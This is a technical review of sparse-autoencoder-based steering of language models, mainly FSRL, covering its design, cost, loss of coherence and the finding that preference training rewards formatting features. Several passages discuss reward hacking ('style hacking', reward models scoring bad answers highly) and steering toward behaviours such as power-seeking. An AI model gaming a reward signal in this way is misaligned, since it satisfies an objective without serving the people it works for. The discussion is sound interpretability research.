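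Other methods control the number of entries directly. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) adds features to a vector one at a time, choosing each by how much it is expected to move the model's pattern of active features towards a target. The paper tests this on seven types of question, such as those about causes or alternatives. For five of them, steering Gemma 2 9B with 100 features made it ask the chosen type more reliably than a prompt did. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) adds a sparsity penalty to BiPO. Keeping 10% to 30% of the vector's dimensions preserved 97% to 100% of its effect on behaviours such as power-seeking, though jailbreak defence was weaker. These dimensions are ordinary activation coordinates with no labels, so having fewer of them does not make the vector easier to interpret. Applying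 such a penalty in YaPO's feature space is an obvious next step.

An auditor could test the existing vectors without retraining by keeping the 10 or 100 largest entries, setting the rest to zero, and measuring how much of the accuracy gain remains. If most of it remains, the labels of those features would be worth reading. Otherwise, YaPO would be better described as a dense vector expressed in more coordinates.

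Each YaPO vector also targets a narrow behaviour, such as answering like someone from Nepal. Preference data for a general assistant covers many kinds of request that need different changes, and Ferrao and colleagues found that one fixed vector was too weak for such data.

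## FSRL: a trained adapter that edits features

Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL) trains a small network that computes a new list of feature edits for each token, whereas YaPO learns one list and applies it to every token of every prompt. Ferrao and colleagues published FSRL in September 2025 and later revised the design and the results. FSRL's training loss comes close to that of retraining the whole model, but the revised adapter makes the model write badly broken text and fail at arithmetic.

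The idea of training in feature space predates FSRL. A 2023 blog post, *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF*, proposed a form of fine-tuning that learns only parameters tied to an SAE's interpretable features. ISaeRFT (interpretable sparse autoencoder representation fine-tuning), a prototype also built before FSRL, learns one multiplier per feature. With a multiplier of 1.5, a feature at strength 2 rises to 3 and an inactive one stays at zero, so ISaeRFT can strengthen or weaken active features but cannot activate inactive ones. Its developer trained the multipliers with DPO on Gemma 2 2B and saw the loss drop within about 20 steps, but had no benchmark results yet. The developer mainly hoped to audit training data by using the multipliers to check, for example, whether a supposedly harmless dataset strengthened a feature for deception.

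### How the adapter edits an activation

FSRL works at a single layer. The language model and the SAE stay frozen, and the only trained parts are a weight matrix W_a and a bias vector b_a, which take the same activation x as the SAE's encoder. On each token the edit has five steps:

1. The SAE encodes x as feature strengths f.
2. The adapter computes one number per feature, z = W_a x + b_a.
3. Soft thresholding turns these numbers into edits v. It moves each number towards zero by a threshold θ, and any number smaller than θ becomes exactly zero:

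   v_i = sign(z_i) · max(|z_i| − θ, 0)

4. The edits are added to the existing strengths, and a ReLU replaces negative results with zero, since the SAE never produces negative strengths.
5. The SAE decodes the new strengths, and the error x − x_hat goes back in, as in clamping.

The result has the same form as YaPO's edit, except that v now depends on the activation:

x′ = x + Σ_i [ReLU(f_i + v_i(x)) − f_i] d_i

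The table follows three features through these steps, with a threshold of 0.2.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter's output z | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Edit v after thresholding | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Existing strength f | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Sum f + v | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Strength after clipping | 1.1 | 0 | 1.4 |

The activation moves by 0.6d₁ − 0.2d₂. The edit to feature 2 was −0.3, but the feature's value was only 0.2, so clipping at zero limited the change to −0.2. As with YaPO, lowering an inactive feature does nothing, so v can include edits with no effect. An auditor should therefore examine the changes that remain after clipping.

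Soft thresholding lets the adapter both raise and lower features, and it leaves most of them unchanged. The first version of FSRL used a plain ReLU in step 3, so it could only raise features, and it had no clipping in step 4.

### Training on fixed pairs

Despite the name, FSRL involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense, since the model never writes responses for scoring. Ferrao and colleagues train the adapter on fixed preference pairs from UltraFeedback, using the SimPO loss plus a penalty on the size of the edits:

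L = L_SimPO + α‖v‖₁

The first version set α to 0.02, the point beyond which sparser edits raised the preference loss too much. The team also tried adapters at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B, and layer 12 gave the lowest loss. An alternative design with JumpReLU thresholds, which penalises the number of edits directly, was hard to tune because the thresholds needed a learning rate about a thousand times higher than the rest of the adapter could tolerate.

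Because the training pairs are fixed, the adapter only edits activations on existing text during training. It never has to continue from text generated under its own steering, so the loss does not measure mistakes that build up over a long answer.

### Size and cost

Ferrao and colleagues call the adapter lightweight. On Gemma 2 2B the SAE has 65,536 features and an activation has 2,304 entries, so W_a contains

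65,536 × 2,304 = 150,994,944

weights, or about 151 million, plus 65,536 biases. That is roughly 6% of the model's 2.6 billion parameters. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 typically has less than half a per cent. A single dense matrix mapping activations to edits at the same layer would need only 5.3 million weights, 28 times fewer. Most of the adapter's size pays for expressing its edits in features.

Training the adapter still takes less memory and time than full fine-tuning. On one NVIDIA GH200 system, training the first version of the adapter took about 55 GB of memory and 50 minutes per pass over the data. Full SimPO training of the same model took 93 GB and an hour and 45 minutes.

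The savings do not apply when running the finished model. Unlike a LoRA update, FSRL's edit depends on which features pass the threshold, so it can't be merged into the original weights. The SAE's encoder and decoder, each as large as the adapter, must also stay in memory.

### Does FSRL inherit LoRA's expressive power?

Ferrao and colleagues relate their edits to LoRA in response to the concern that an adapter at one layer might be too limited to reproduce what preference training does to a whole model.

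Suppose the adapter edits k features on some token. Put the k feature directions side by side in a matrix B, and the matching k rows of W_a in a matrix A. Leaving aside the constants from the biases and thresholds, and any clipping, the edited activation is

x′ = x + BAx

A later weight matrix W that reads this activation then computes

Wx′ = (W + WBA)x

The added matrix WBA has rank at most k, and A and B may change from token to token because different tokens may activate different edits. An FSRL edit is therefore equivalent to a low-rank update to W that depends on the input.

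*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, suitable LoRA adapters can turn one transformer into any other of the same size. The next step in the argument is that if FSRL's edits are LoRA updates, FSRL should be able to express the changes that post-training makes.

The algebra is correct, but it supports a much weaker claim. For any nonzero activation x and any edit Δ, the rank-one matrix Δxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to Δ. So every form of steering, including adding a random vector, is equivalent to an input-dependent low-rank update, which means this description doesn't distinguish FSRL from methods that barely work.

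The larger gap is that LoRA is powerful because it can learn any update of a given rank, while FSRL can produce only some of those updates. An adapter that always output zero would also produce only valid LoRA updates, even though it would have no effect on the model.

The theorem's conditions also differ greatly from FSRL's. Zeng and Lee place adapters on the attention weights of every block, add a few more at the end of the network, and allow the biases to change too. They generally need a rank of half the embedding size, which would be 1,152 for Gemma 2 2B. FSRL acts at one layer, and the revised version edits about 95 features per token. The theorem applies to transformers without skip connections, and therefore without the residual stream that FSRL edits. It proves that good adapters exist, but not that training will find them.

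Another of their results shows why location matters. In a fully connected network with random weights, retraining every layer except the first cannot reproduce even a single-layer target, because the frozen first layer discards or scrambles information that later layers can't restore. FSRL likewise leaves everything before layer 12 unchanged. Trained layers preserve far more useful information than random ones, so FSRL need not fail, but a guarantee for adapters throughout a network does not extend to an adapter in one place.

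Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, offer a better basis for comparing the two kinds of change. They ask which small activation edits have the same effect as small weight updates. A modern MLP layer computes

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

and outputs W_d m, where h is its input, φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A small change to W_g or W_u enters the calculation in the same way as a change to h. A change to W_d adds a further term, (ΔW_d)m, which an edit before the layer has no direct way to supply but an edit after it can. Editing the whole residual stream at the end of a block goes further, because it also covers the attention layer and the skip connection. In their measurements the MLP's output made up only 40% to 70% of the size of the block's output.

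FSRL edits the residual stream too, so this analysis supports its choice of site. But Adila and colleagues put an adapter after every block, because their equivalence requires changes throughout the model. Their adapters are small dense networks:

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

These adapters have 0.04% as many trained parameters as the model has in total, and they came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average over six tasks. On Llama 3.2 1B the average gap was 0.2 points, compared with 2.2 for LoRA. Adila and colleagues note that their experiments do not separate the benefit of the site from the benefit of editing every layer, the distinction that matters for FSRL.

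The equivalence also holds only for small changes, and even then the two methods can express different functions. Retraining an MLP's output weights does not change what the skip connection carries past the MLP. An edit at the end of the block acts on the sum of the MLP's output and the skip connection, and may be unable to separate them. When the team trained both kinds of adapter together and forced them to write in perpendicular directions, the combination often beat either one alone.

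The dictionary probably doesn't limit what the adapter can do. With 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and no penalty on the edits, the adapter could in principle approximate any linear edit at layer 12. The limits come from using one layer and few features, and only experiments, not this theory, can show how much those two constraints restrict the adapter.

### Comparison with fixed vectors

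The simplest alternative to the adapter is to add one vector everywhere. Ferrao and colleagues built two such vectors from 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each is the average difference between the better and worse responses at their last token, one computed on the raw activations, as in CAA, and the other on the SAE's features, as in SAS. The table gives the SimPO loss on held-out pairs for Gemma 2 2B at different steering strengths.

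| Method | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 5.69 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.66 | 5.64 |
| SAS | 5.64 | 5.58 | 5.46 | 5.39 | 6.14 |

The best fixed vector reached 5.39. The unmodified model had a loss of 6.99, FSRL 2.58 and full SimPO training 2.19.

These losses are easier to read as differences in probability. With the settings used here (β = 10, γ = 5), and if every pair had the same loss, a loss of 6.99 would mean that the worse response has the higher average log-probability per token, by 0.20. At 5.39 the worse response would still be higher, by 0.04. At 2.58 the better response would be higher by 0.25, and at 2.19 by 0.29. These conversions are rough because real pairs vary, but they put FSRL much nearer to full training than to a fixed vector.

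The sweep seems inconsistent with the loss of 6.99 reported for the unmodified model. CAA already has a loss of 5.69 at a strength of 0.1, and making the vector twenty times stronger lowers it by only 0.05. A vector's effect should vanish as its strength approaches zero, so both rows suggest an unsteered loss of about 5.7. The 6.99 figure may come from a different evaluation setting. If so, the best fixed vector lowered the loss by about 0.3, and CAA barely changed it.

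Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a single vector, even a trained one such as BiPO's, lacks the capacity for a dataset as varied as UltraFeedback. The claim about trained vectors is plausible but untested. FSRL minimises the SimPO loss directly, whereas CAA and SAS compute their vectors by averaging, so the gap between 5.39 and 2.58 combines the benefits of training and of adapting to each token. Training a YaPO vector on the same pairs would separate the two.

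The team also tested whether the adapter benefits from varying how many features it edits. Using an earlier soft-threshold design, they kept only the largest edits, with the same number for every input. The best restricted version kept 1.6% of the dictionary and reached a loss of 2.69, while the unrestricted adapter reached 2.60 and edited 0.55% on average. This is hard to interpret as evidence for a flexible budget, because the restricted version never matched the unrestricted one, even with cut-offs up to 12.8%, more than twenty times the average. A cut-off that far above the number of edits in use should have removed the difference, and there is no explanation for why it didn't.

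### Two versions, two pictures

The first version of the paper presented FSRL as a gentler form of preference training. In the revision, the method keeps its main advantage, a low preference loss with readable edits, but is no longer much gentler. The table collects the results on Gemma 2 2B. Its last three rows show successive designs of the adapter.

| Model | Features edited per token | SimPO loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
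|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 6.99 | 55.75 | 53.15 |
| Full SimPO | – | 2.19 | 61.35 | 4.40 |
| ReLU, no clipping | 930 | 2.71 | 58.50 | 30.40 |
| Soft threshold, no clipping | 360 | 2.60 | 56.17 | 44.05 |
| Soft threshold with clipping (final) | 95 | 2.58 | 56.10 | 7.05 |

The first version of the paper reported the ReLU adapter, which lost 23 points on GSM8K, while full SimPO lost 49. Ferrao and colleagues could then describe FSRL as trading a smaller gain in preference for less damage to reasoning. The final adapter has a slightly lower preference loss but lost 46 points on GSM8K, almost as many as full SimPO. Its TruthfulQA score is indistinguishable from the unmodified model's, given errors of about 1.6 points, so it also lacks full SimPO's gain on that test.

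The adapter worked better when it could lower features as well as raise them. The soft-threshold design without clipping, which can do both, had a lower loss than the ReLU adapter, made fewer than half as many edits, and preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability. An adapter that can only raise features, like the ReLU one, would have to counteract an unwanted feature by raising many others.

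The final design is far sparser, which Ferrao and colleagues attribute to the clipping. They suggest that keeping feature strengths non-negative matches the conditions the SAE was trained for. Clipping should also increase sparsity because an edit that lowers an inactive feature then has no effect on the output but still adds to the L1 penalty, so training tends to remove it.

The comparison can't confirm either account because the final design also uses a different SAE, with about 73 features active per token instead of about 21. The team switched after discovering that Neuronpedia had no labels for the earlier SAE, which also casts doubt on the labels in the first version's analysis. The drop from 44.05 to 7.05 on GSM8K could come from the new SAE or from the clipping. Testing an adapter with the new SAE and no clipping would help to separate their effects.

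The final design is the best of the three on preference loss and sparsity, and Ferrao and colleagues say the comparison validates it. The middle design looks better for anyone who wants to use the steered model, because it has nearly the same preference loss and drops 9 points on GSM8K instead of 46. However, its list of edits is almost four times as long.

The MMLU gains in the first version may not reflect added knowledge. The unmodified model scored 30.14%, the ReLU adapter 38.12% and full SimPO 50.28%. The unmodified model's score is close to guessing, whereas Bounhar and colleagues measured 57.58% for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B without steering. The low starting score probably reflects how the test presented the questions or read the answers, and preference training may have only made the model better at answering in the expected form.

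### The loss of coherence

FSRL did no better on the larger model, Gemma 2 9B. It lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.73% to 0.00% and the win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, from 34.71% to 0.20%. The AlpacaEval result is more informative because preference training is supposed to make answers to ordinary requests more appealing.

Sample answers show why the judge rejected them. Asked for famous actors who began on Broadway, the unmodified model gave a clear but unreliable list, which wrongly credits Robert De Niro with *The Godfather*. The steered model's answer began "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers" and continued without spaces and with stray asterisks, underscores, and Korean or Japanese characters. Answers about the names of US states and the music of the 1920s had similar faults. A GSM8K score of zero may therefore be a poor measure of the steered model's arithmetic,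 because a model that can't put spaces between words will rarely produce an answer that can be scored.

Ferrao and colleagues blame SimPO's lack of a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which in RLHF usually keeps a model close to its starting point.

A small calculation shows how far a model can drift without one. In an earlier example, the average log-probability per token was −1.0 for the better response and −1.2 for the worse, which gave a loss of about 3.05. Suppose training lowers these averages to −3.0 and −3.5. The model is now much less likely to write either response, and the probability of a typical token in the better one has fallen from 37% to 5%. The loss still improves to 0.69, because the gap between the two averages has grown from 0.2 to 0.5.

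The full fine-tuning runs support this explanation. To get coherent text from the fully trained 2B model, the team had to lower the learning rate to a quarter of the value that the SimPO paper used for a 9B model. When the loss does not restrain the model, the main restraint is a low learning rate. The adapter's learning rate was two and a half times the full model's. Ferrao and colleagues expected the L1 penalty to keep training stable, but it limits the total size of the edits, not their effect on the text.

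The missing KL penalty can't fully explain the collapse. The soft-threshold adapter without clipping used the same loss, also without a KL penalty, and reached nearly the same loss value, but still scored 44.05% on GSM8K. SimPO allows the collapse, but something about the final design or its SAE caused it. One possibility is that with 95 edits instead of 360, each edit must be stronger to have the same overall effect.

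Trained activation edits do not generally damage arithmetic either. Adila and colleagues trained their dense adapters on GSM8K with actual reinforcement learning, in which a small reasoning model wrote its own solutions. Accuracy rose from 10.2% to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA. In a separate experiment, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, and their adapters scored 11.34% on AlpacaEval 2.0, close to the 11.49% of full fine-tuning. These adapters differ from FSRL in almost every respect, including the loss, but they show that an adapter can edit the residual stream heavily and leave a model able to write and calculate.

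### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a more general account of this kind of failure. Their paper, from February 2026, describes weight training, LoRA and steering as versions of one operation. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias b, and every method changes one or both:

h_(i+1) = (W + m₁ΔW)h_i + (b + m₂Δb)

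Fine-tuning a layer changes W and b, LoRA usually changes only W, and a fixed steering vector changes only b. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ scale these changes, so an experimenter can strengthen or weaken a trained LoRA adapter, as they can a steering vector. FSRL acts like a change to both W and b, but ΔW and Δb depend on which features pass the threshold and which are clipped. They stay fixed across tokens for which both sets of features are the same.

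The more useful part of the paper is a way to measure two effects separately. For a question q, take one answer A₊ that shows the target behaviour and a matching answer A₋ that shows its opposite. Preference is the log-odds between them:

log [P(A₊|q) / P(A₋|q)]

Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer at all:

log [(P(A₊|q) + P(A₋|q)) / (1 − P(A₊|q) − P(A₋|q))]

If the two answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, preference is 1.10 and utility is −0.41. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.20 while utility drops to −2.20. The steered model favours the target answer more strongly over the other, but it now produces neither answer 90% of the time. SimPO's loss depends on a length-adjusted version of preference and has no term resembling utility.

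Xu and colleagues varied the strength of local weight updates, LoRA adapters and steering vectors on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks covered psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. For all three interventions, preference rose almost in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest with little or no intervention and fell as the strength grew in either direction.

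Their explanation is that a model's normal activations lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger activation space, and that later layers can only process activations near it properly. A small push along a preference direction keeps activations close to the surface, but a large one moves them off it and the output breaks down. Curves based on this idea mostly explain over 95% of the variance in the measurements. Since the curves have several adjustable parameters, this fit is better evidence for the shape of the decline than for its cause.

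The utility measure is also narrow because it records the probability of two particular texts. A model that starts to give equally good answers in different words would appear to have lost utility. The study changes one behaviour at a time at a fixed strength, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds when the strength varies with the input, as it does in FSRL.

Even so, the distinction suggests a remedy. Their training method, SPLIT, adds the ordinary language-modelling loss on both answers to a term that widens the gap between them:

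L = λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · ReLU(θ − (L₋ − L₊))

Here L₊ and L₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers likely. The last term becomes zero once the gap exceeds the margin θ, so the loss no longer rewards a wider gap. For steering vectors on Gemma, SPLIT raised the combined AxBench score to 1.65, compared with 1.56 for the best alternative objective and 1.45 for plain fine-tuning on example answers. For LoRA and local weight updates on the same model, the alternative objective scored slightly higher.

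FSRL could add a KL penalty or a language-modelling term on the better response as a safeguard, without changing its architecture. Switching to DPO would be a weaker safeguard, because DPO's loss can fall while both responses become less likely, even with a reference model.

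## FSRL: what the adapter's edits say about preference training

Even an adapter that ruins a model's writing can be informative, because each of its edits acts on a labelled feature. Ferrao and colleagues used the labels to study what preference training rewards, and they conclude that it rewards style and formatting far more than concepts such as honesty. In an appendix, they call this "style hacking", meaning that the adapter satisfies the training objective by changing how answers are presented instead of making them better. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it.

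On Gemma 2 2B, most of the adapter's reduction in preference loss depends on features labelled as related to formatting. The evidence from the 9B model is much weaker, and the paper doesn't test whether ordinary preference training works the same way.

### Sorting features by their labels

The team had DeepSeek V3, a language model, answer two yes-or-no questions about every Neuronpedia label for each dictionary. This cost about $20.

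The first question was whether the label is "alignment-related". The prompt's examples include ethics, deception, flattery, power-seeking and refusal, but also violence, racial and political bias, self-awareness, and complex planning "even if not inherently harmful". The second question was whether the label is "formatting-related", which the paper calls style. Its examples include punctuation, capital letters, line breaks, bullet points, code formatting, text length, repetition and markers of formal or informal tone. A label can fit both categories or neither.

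The alignment and style categories are both very broad. Alignment would include a feature for descriptions of street fights, which has little to do with whether an assistant is honest. "Style" here mostly means the mechanics of written text, such as full stops, so an adapter that relies on style features isn't necessarily making answers more polished or charming.

To check the classifier, one team member manually sorted 300 randomly chosen labels for each category and model, without seeing the classifier's output.

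| Model and category | Both yes | Both no | Only classifier yes | Only human yes | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 27 | 227 | 22 | 24 | 84.7% | 0.448 |
| 2B, style | 69 | 201 | 5 | 25 | 90.0% | 0.764 |
| 9B, alignment | 27 | 238 | 24 | 11 | 88.3% | 0.548 |
| 9B, style | 23 | 228 | 5 | 44 | 83.7% | 0.461 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. With TP, TN, FP and FN standing for the four counts in the order of the table, it is

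MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

For alignment on the 2B model this gives 5,601 / 12,497, or 0.448. Accuracy is misleading here because most labels belong to neither category. A classifier that always answered no would have scored 83.0% on the first row, where DeepSeek scored only 84.7%.

The classifier is good at recognising style on the 2B model, where the human agreed with 69 of its 74 positive answers. It is much less reliable for alignment, where the human judged that nearly half the labels it put in that group did not belong, on both models. On the 9B model, it also missed 44 of the 67 labels that the human considered style, which affects several of the later results.

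Both the classifier and the human judged only the wording of a label, so their agreement doesn't show that the label describes the feature correctly. Neuronpedia's labels came without quality scores, and the team lacked the resources to compute them.

### More style features, fewer alignment features

With the features sorted into categories, Ferrao and colleagues compared the active features with and without the adapter. They used each category's share of the active features because the adapter changes the total number of active features, and a raw count would rise for every category.

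Style features' share of the active features rose by about 155% on the 2B model and 256% on the 9B model, while the alignment share fell by about 44% and 54%. These changes are relative, so a rise of 155% would take a category from, say, 20% of the active features to 51%. The final adapter therefore brings in many style features.

This doesn't show that the style features cause the drop in loss. An adapter may edit a feature often but so weakly that the output hardly changes, or it may edit several features whose effects cancel. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature's activation had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it. *DSPA* (2026) likewise treats causal influence, not just frequency, as important for steering.

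### Removing the edits

To test for a causal effect, the team set the adapter's edits to all style features to zero, kept its other edits, and measured the SimPO loss again. They then did the same for the alignment features. The table gives the results for the final adapter on the 2B model, where the loss with all edits in place is 2.58.

| | Style | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the category | 15,391 | 11,143 |
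| Rise in loss when their edits are removed | 2.54 | 0.05 |
| Rise per feature | 0.000165 | 0.0000045 |

The ratio of the two rates is about 37 to 1, but the exact figure means little because the alignment effect is so small. The published losses are rounded to two decimal places, so the true alignment rise could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06, which alone would allow a ratio between about 31 and 46. But the style edits clearly matter, since removing them raises the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing the alignment edits leaves it almost unchanged.

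On the 9B model, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 5.5 to 1, although the paper's appendix uses 4.83. With both categories removed, the 9B adapter keeps roughly 55% of its improvement in loss. Comparing only style and alignment therefore leaves out more than half of the effect, which acts through features that the classifier put in neither category.

Another weakness of dividing by category size is that it counts features the adapter never edits. The adapter edits a small group of features orders of magnitude more often than most. An alternative is to estimate how much an average edit contributes. On the 9B model, the shift in active features multiplied the ratio of style to alignment features by 3.56 / 0.46, or about 7.7, which is larger than the ratio of 5.5 in loss per feature. If each category's share of active features is a fair guide to how many edits it receives, an average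 style edit contributes only about three quarters as much as an average alignment edit, and the adapter relies on style features because it uses so many of them. On the 2B model, the total effects of the two categories differ by about 50 to 1, which is probably too much for frequency of use to explain.

### Allowing for wrong classifications

Ferrao and colleagues checked whether the classifier's mistakes could have produced the gap. They assumed that features wrongly included in a category contribute nothing to the rise in loss, so each correctly classified feature must contribute more. The alignment category contains more mistakes, so its per-feature rate increases more and the ratio shrinks.

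The correction multiplies the ratio by the alignment classifier's precision (the fraction of its positive answers that the human agreed with) and divides it by the style classifier's. For the 2B model:

36.78 × (27/49) / (69/74) ≈ 21.7

For the 9B model the same steps take 4.83 down to 3.1, or 5.5 down to 3.5.

This is not the worst case the paper calls it, because it assumes that the classifier's mistakes are harmless. The adapter uses some features much more than others, so a few heavily used features in the wrong category could change the ratio a great deal. The correction also ignores features that the classifier missed. By the human's count, the classifier missed almost half the alignment features on the 2B model, and removing only the ones it found would understate what alignment features do. The precision figures also come from small samples, such as 28 labels for style on the 9B model.

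A better check would be to take the hundred or so style features that the adapter edits most, have people read the texts that activate them, and repeat the ablation with only the features that really concern style.

### An accidental control

Style features also mattered more than alignment features in two earlier designs of the adapter. Ferrao and colleagues took this as a sign that the finding was robust. The table shows how much the loss rose when they removed each category's edits from these adapters on the 2B model.

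| Design | Alignment removed | Style removed | Both removed | Style-to-alignment ratio per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.94 | 1.2 |
| Soft threshold, no clipping | 0.28 | 1.61 | 3.00 | 4.2 |

These results probably don't concern style and alignment. The earlier adapters used a different SAE, for which Neuronpedia turned out to have no labels. Yet the published category sizes (11,143 and 15,391) and the results of the 300 hand checks are identical for the old and new SAEs. Two separately trained SAEs would not produce the same counts, so it looks as if the team attached the new SAE's labels to the old SAE's features, which would make the labels effectively random.

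The activation data fit this explanation. In the old SAE, alignment features made up 17.0% of the dictionary and 17.1% to 17.6% of the active features, while style features made up 23.5% of the dictionary and 24.4% to 25.3% of the active features. Random labels would produce this match. In the final version, by contrast, the same share of the 2B dictionary carries about half of the total activation strength. The mix-up would also explain why the middle design's most frequently edited features had unrelated labels, such as Japanese words, chemical compounds, and healthcare and employment. Ferrao and colleagues read the lack of a theme as evidence that the adapter's strategy was spread over many features.

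If this is right, the earlier ablations are a useful control, because they removed two large and more or less arbitrary groups of features. One group was 4.2 times as important per feature as the other, presumably because it happened to contain more of the heavily used features. The final 2B ratio of 37 is far higher than that, so it is unlikely to be an accident of grouping, but the 9B ratio of about 5 is close enough to 4.2 that it could be.

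The control also changes the meaning of another result. In the middle design, removing the two groups separately raised the loss by 0.28 and 1.61, a total of 1.89, but removing both together raised it by 3.00. Ferrao and colleagues suggested that this extra loss shows the model's representations of style and alignment are entangled. If the groups were arbitrary, a simpler explanation is that many edits push the output in similar directions, so each group partly compensates when the other is removed, but neither can when both are removed. Any two large groups might behave this way.

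The control is weak because it uses only two earlier adapters, both of which made several times as many edits per token as the final one. With fewer edits, the importance of an arbitrary group of features might vary even more. The proper test, which requires no new training, is to draw many random groups of 15,391 and 11,143 features, remove each from the final adapter, and count how often the ratio reaches 5 or 37.

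### The same five features

The paper shows answers to three prompts, on Broadway actors, the names of US states and the music of the 1920s, and lists the five strongest edits for each. The answers must come from the 2B model, because the feature numbers go up to 63,616 and the 9B dictionary has only about 16,000 features.

| Label of the feature | Actors | State names | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
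| Legal proceedings and evidence | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Start of a document | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Formal mathematical notation | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Structure of technical documents | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Punctuation around speech | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The same features appear in the same order whatever the topic. Ferrao and colleagues call this pattern the adapter's "formatting mask".

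Each of the five strongest edits is 1.38 to 1.40 times as strong for the music prompt as for the actors prompt, and 0.92 to 0.96 times as strong for the state names prompt. This suggests that together they act almost like a single fixed vector that the adapter scales up or down. That is surprising in a method designed to compute a new edit for each token, and it bears on the argument that a fixed vector cannot represent preferences as varied as those in UltraFeedback. Three prompts and five edits out of about 95 are very little evidence, but anyone with the trained adapter could check how much of its total effect comes from one direction.

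The labels also only partly fit the "formatting" description. The adapter's strongest edit raises a feature labelled "legal proceedings", which is a topic, not formatting, under the classifier's instructions. Either the label is wrong, as labels often are, or the strongest edit isn't a style edit.

The adapter's answers also have no spaces between the words, which makes it hard to argue that it has learned to value presentation. It trained only on existing responses, so training never required it to generate answers that people would like, and editing formatting features was an effective way to lower the loss. This shows a weakness in the loss, but not necessarily in the people or reward models whose preferences the data records.

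Other evidence suggests that reward models have such a weakness. *HARVE* (2026) looks for exploitable directions inside reward models, which make them give high scores to bad answers, and compares these with a direction for style and elaboration. The two kinds of direction overlap considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40. Removing only the style direction, or only the part of the exploitable direction unrelated to style, brought limited gains. Removing the whole exploitable direction made the reward models prefer the better answer 16.67 percentage points more often on the kinds of question targeted. A reward model also scored the UltraFeedback pairs used for FSRL, so that data may well contain a bias towards style, mixed with other biases.

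### Training without the style features

Zeroing a trained adapter's edits to one category of features can exaggerate how much that category matters, because the adapter learned the remaining edits together with the removed ones. Ferrao and colleagues therefore also trained new adapters that could not edit style features.

On the 2B model, the new adapter reached a loss of 3.90. The standard adapter had reached 2.58, and removing its style edits raised that to 5.12. Training the adapter to use other features thus avoided almost half of this increase (1.22 of 2.54). Style features are useful to the adapter, but other features can partly replace them.

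The benchmark results are mixed.

| | Standard adapter | Style features masked |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, TruthfulQA | 56.10 | 60.13 |
| 2B, GSM8K | 7.05 | 1.97 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 0.00 | 18.57 |

Masking raised the TruthfulQA score by 4 points on the 2B model, bringing it close to the 61.35 of full SimPO training, but by only 0.8 points on the 9B model. It lowered the GSM8K score on the 2B model and raised it on the 9B model, which still scored far below the unmodified model's 75.73. On AlpacaEval, masking reversed only part of the drop in win rate that the adapter had caused. So the style edits cause some of the damage, but much of it remains when they are masked.

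To explain the difference between the models, the team measured how much of each unmodified model's activity passes through the style features:

style share = (sum of the strengths of style features) / (sum of the strengths of all features)

Across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU, the share was 46% to 53% on the 2B model and 16% to 21% on the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues infer that style features are central to the smaller model, so an adapter without them has to use less suitable features and disrupts the model's reasoning. They suggest that style features are a side channel in the larger model, and that masking them mostly removes noise.

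The classifier's errors could also explain the gap between the models. In the hand-checked sample for the 9B model, the human counted 67 style labels and the classifier only 28. If the missed features are as active as those it found, the true style share on the 9B model would be about 2.4 times as high, or roughly 45% on average. Correcting the 2B average in the same way raises it from about 50% to about 64%. This would remove most of the gap. The missed labels would also mean that the 9B adapter, supposedly trained without style features, could still edit most of them.

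The two dictionaries also differ in size and sparsity. The 2B dictionary has about 65,000 features with 73 active per token, and the 9B dictionary has about 16,000 with 130 active. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model's size from that of its dictionary. On the 2B model, the GSM8K score changed from 7% to 2%, but both versions of the model can barely do arithmetic, so the drop is weak evidence about reasoning.

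The masked 2B adapter's answers mostly have normal spacing and are far more florid than the unmodified model's. The unmodified model began one answer by calling the origins of US state names a fascinating blend of influences, while the masked version wrote of "the genesis of American state appellations" and a tapestry of colonial history. Its list of 1920s music attributes a "Rhapsody in C-&-F" to Duke Ellington. Ferrao and colleagues take the more dramatic tone as a sign that SimPO does make answers more compelling once the formatting edits are removed.

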